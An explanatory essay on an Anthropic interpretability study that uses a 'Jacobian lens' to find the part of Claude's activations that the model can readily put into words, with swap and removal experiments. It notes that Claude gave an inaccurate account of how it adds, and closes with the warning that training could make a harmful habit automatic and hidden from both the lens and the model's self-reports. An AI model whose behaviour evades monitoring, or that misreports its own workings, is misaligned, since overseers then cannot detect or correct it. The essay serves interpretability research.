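In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of how much of a model's activity is ready to be put into words. It examines which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. Its scope is narrower than that of natural language autoencoders, which generate a description of a whole activation.

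Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, starts with a small change to an activation in one layer. The researchers calculate how this changes the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in this activation)

word scores = W × J × h

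Here h is the activation to be read, J is a table of averaged effects, and W is the part of the model that turns final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a list that people can read. The effects are averaged because an activation might lead to a word in one text only through some peculiarity of that text. With averaging, the lens picks out activations that tend to make the model produce the word across many contexts.

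The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee's team therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and call the set of activations they can build this way the *J-space*. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. The method found little of interest in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly found the next word.

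About 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, but there were fewer separate ideas, since several words can express parts of one idea, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

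This small part of the activity strongly affects some tasks. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee's team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then compared the J-space with the rest of the activation on 90 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step. Without using the lens, they measured how the model represented each question's intermediate idea, then split that representation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping in another idea's J-space part made the model give the answer for that idea in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent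 when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

### With the easily named part removed

To find out what the model could do without the J-space, Gurnee's team removed the ten most active directions at each token, over a range of layers. They left in place the words that the model was about to produce. Even with the heaviest version of this removal, the model did about as well as before on many tasks, including answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding answers in a passage and recognising grammatical sentences.

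Performance fell most on multi-step questions, where accuracy dropped to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because the written text held the intermediate results.

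This experiment removed only some of the ten strongest J-space directions, so the abilities that survived might still depend on weaker J-space activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the study, overstates the removal by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely".

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing one concept. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

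Dehaene and Naccache see a similar division in people, who parse sentences and recognise faces automatically. They note that introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect the same is true of Claude, though they say the evidence is still thin. One of their examples is Claude's inaccurate explanation of how it adds.

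### Hard for the model to say, easy for a person

Even if the J-space holds at most a tenth of the variance, people may have words for much of what the other nine tenths represents. The lens measures only what a model can readily put into words.

The best example is how Claude decides where to break a line. When it continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it keeps track of how many characters it has written. During this task, the lens showed no numbers, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65. Any reader understands what a character count is, but the model used the count automatically when breaking lines, without putting it into the form it uses for answering questions.

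Gurnee's team found that most features outside the J-space deal with grammar and other routine tasks. Linguists describe rules of grammar that native speakers follow but can't state, and interpretability researchers could do the same for a network. For example, researchers have described the clock method that one network uses for modular addition, though that network can output only numbers.

Even things in the J-space can be hard to explain. Some of the lens's word lists made no sense to the researchers. The lens can also name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", an attempt to hide instructions in a model's input, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model connects them.

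These results make the weak version of explanatory optimism harder to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" of a network's behaviour could mean most of the variance. An account could then succeed by explaining grammar and bookkeeping while leaving out the small part that Claude relies on for multi-step reasoning. An account of the J-space alone would fail, even if it correctly predicted how the model's answers would change when someone replaced "spider" with "ant". Counting the tasks an account explains, instead of the variance, would give a different result, which would depend on the tasks chosen.

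A model's answers about its own computation draw mainly on the J-space, so they may be a reasonable guide to the intermediate steps of a problem like the one about the spider, but a poor guide to processes that run automatically. Gurnee's team warn that training could make a harmful habit automatic, so that it no longer shows up in the lens. Asking the model about the habit might not reveal it either, so researchers would have to look for it in the rest of the network and find their own words for it.
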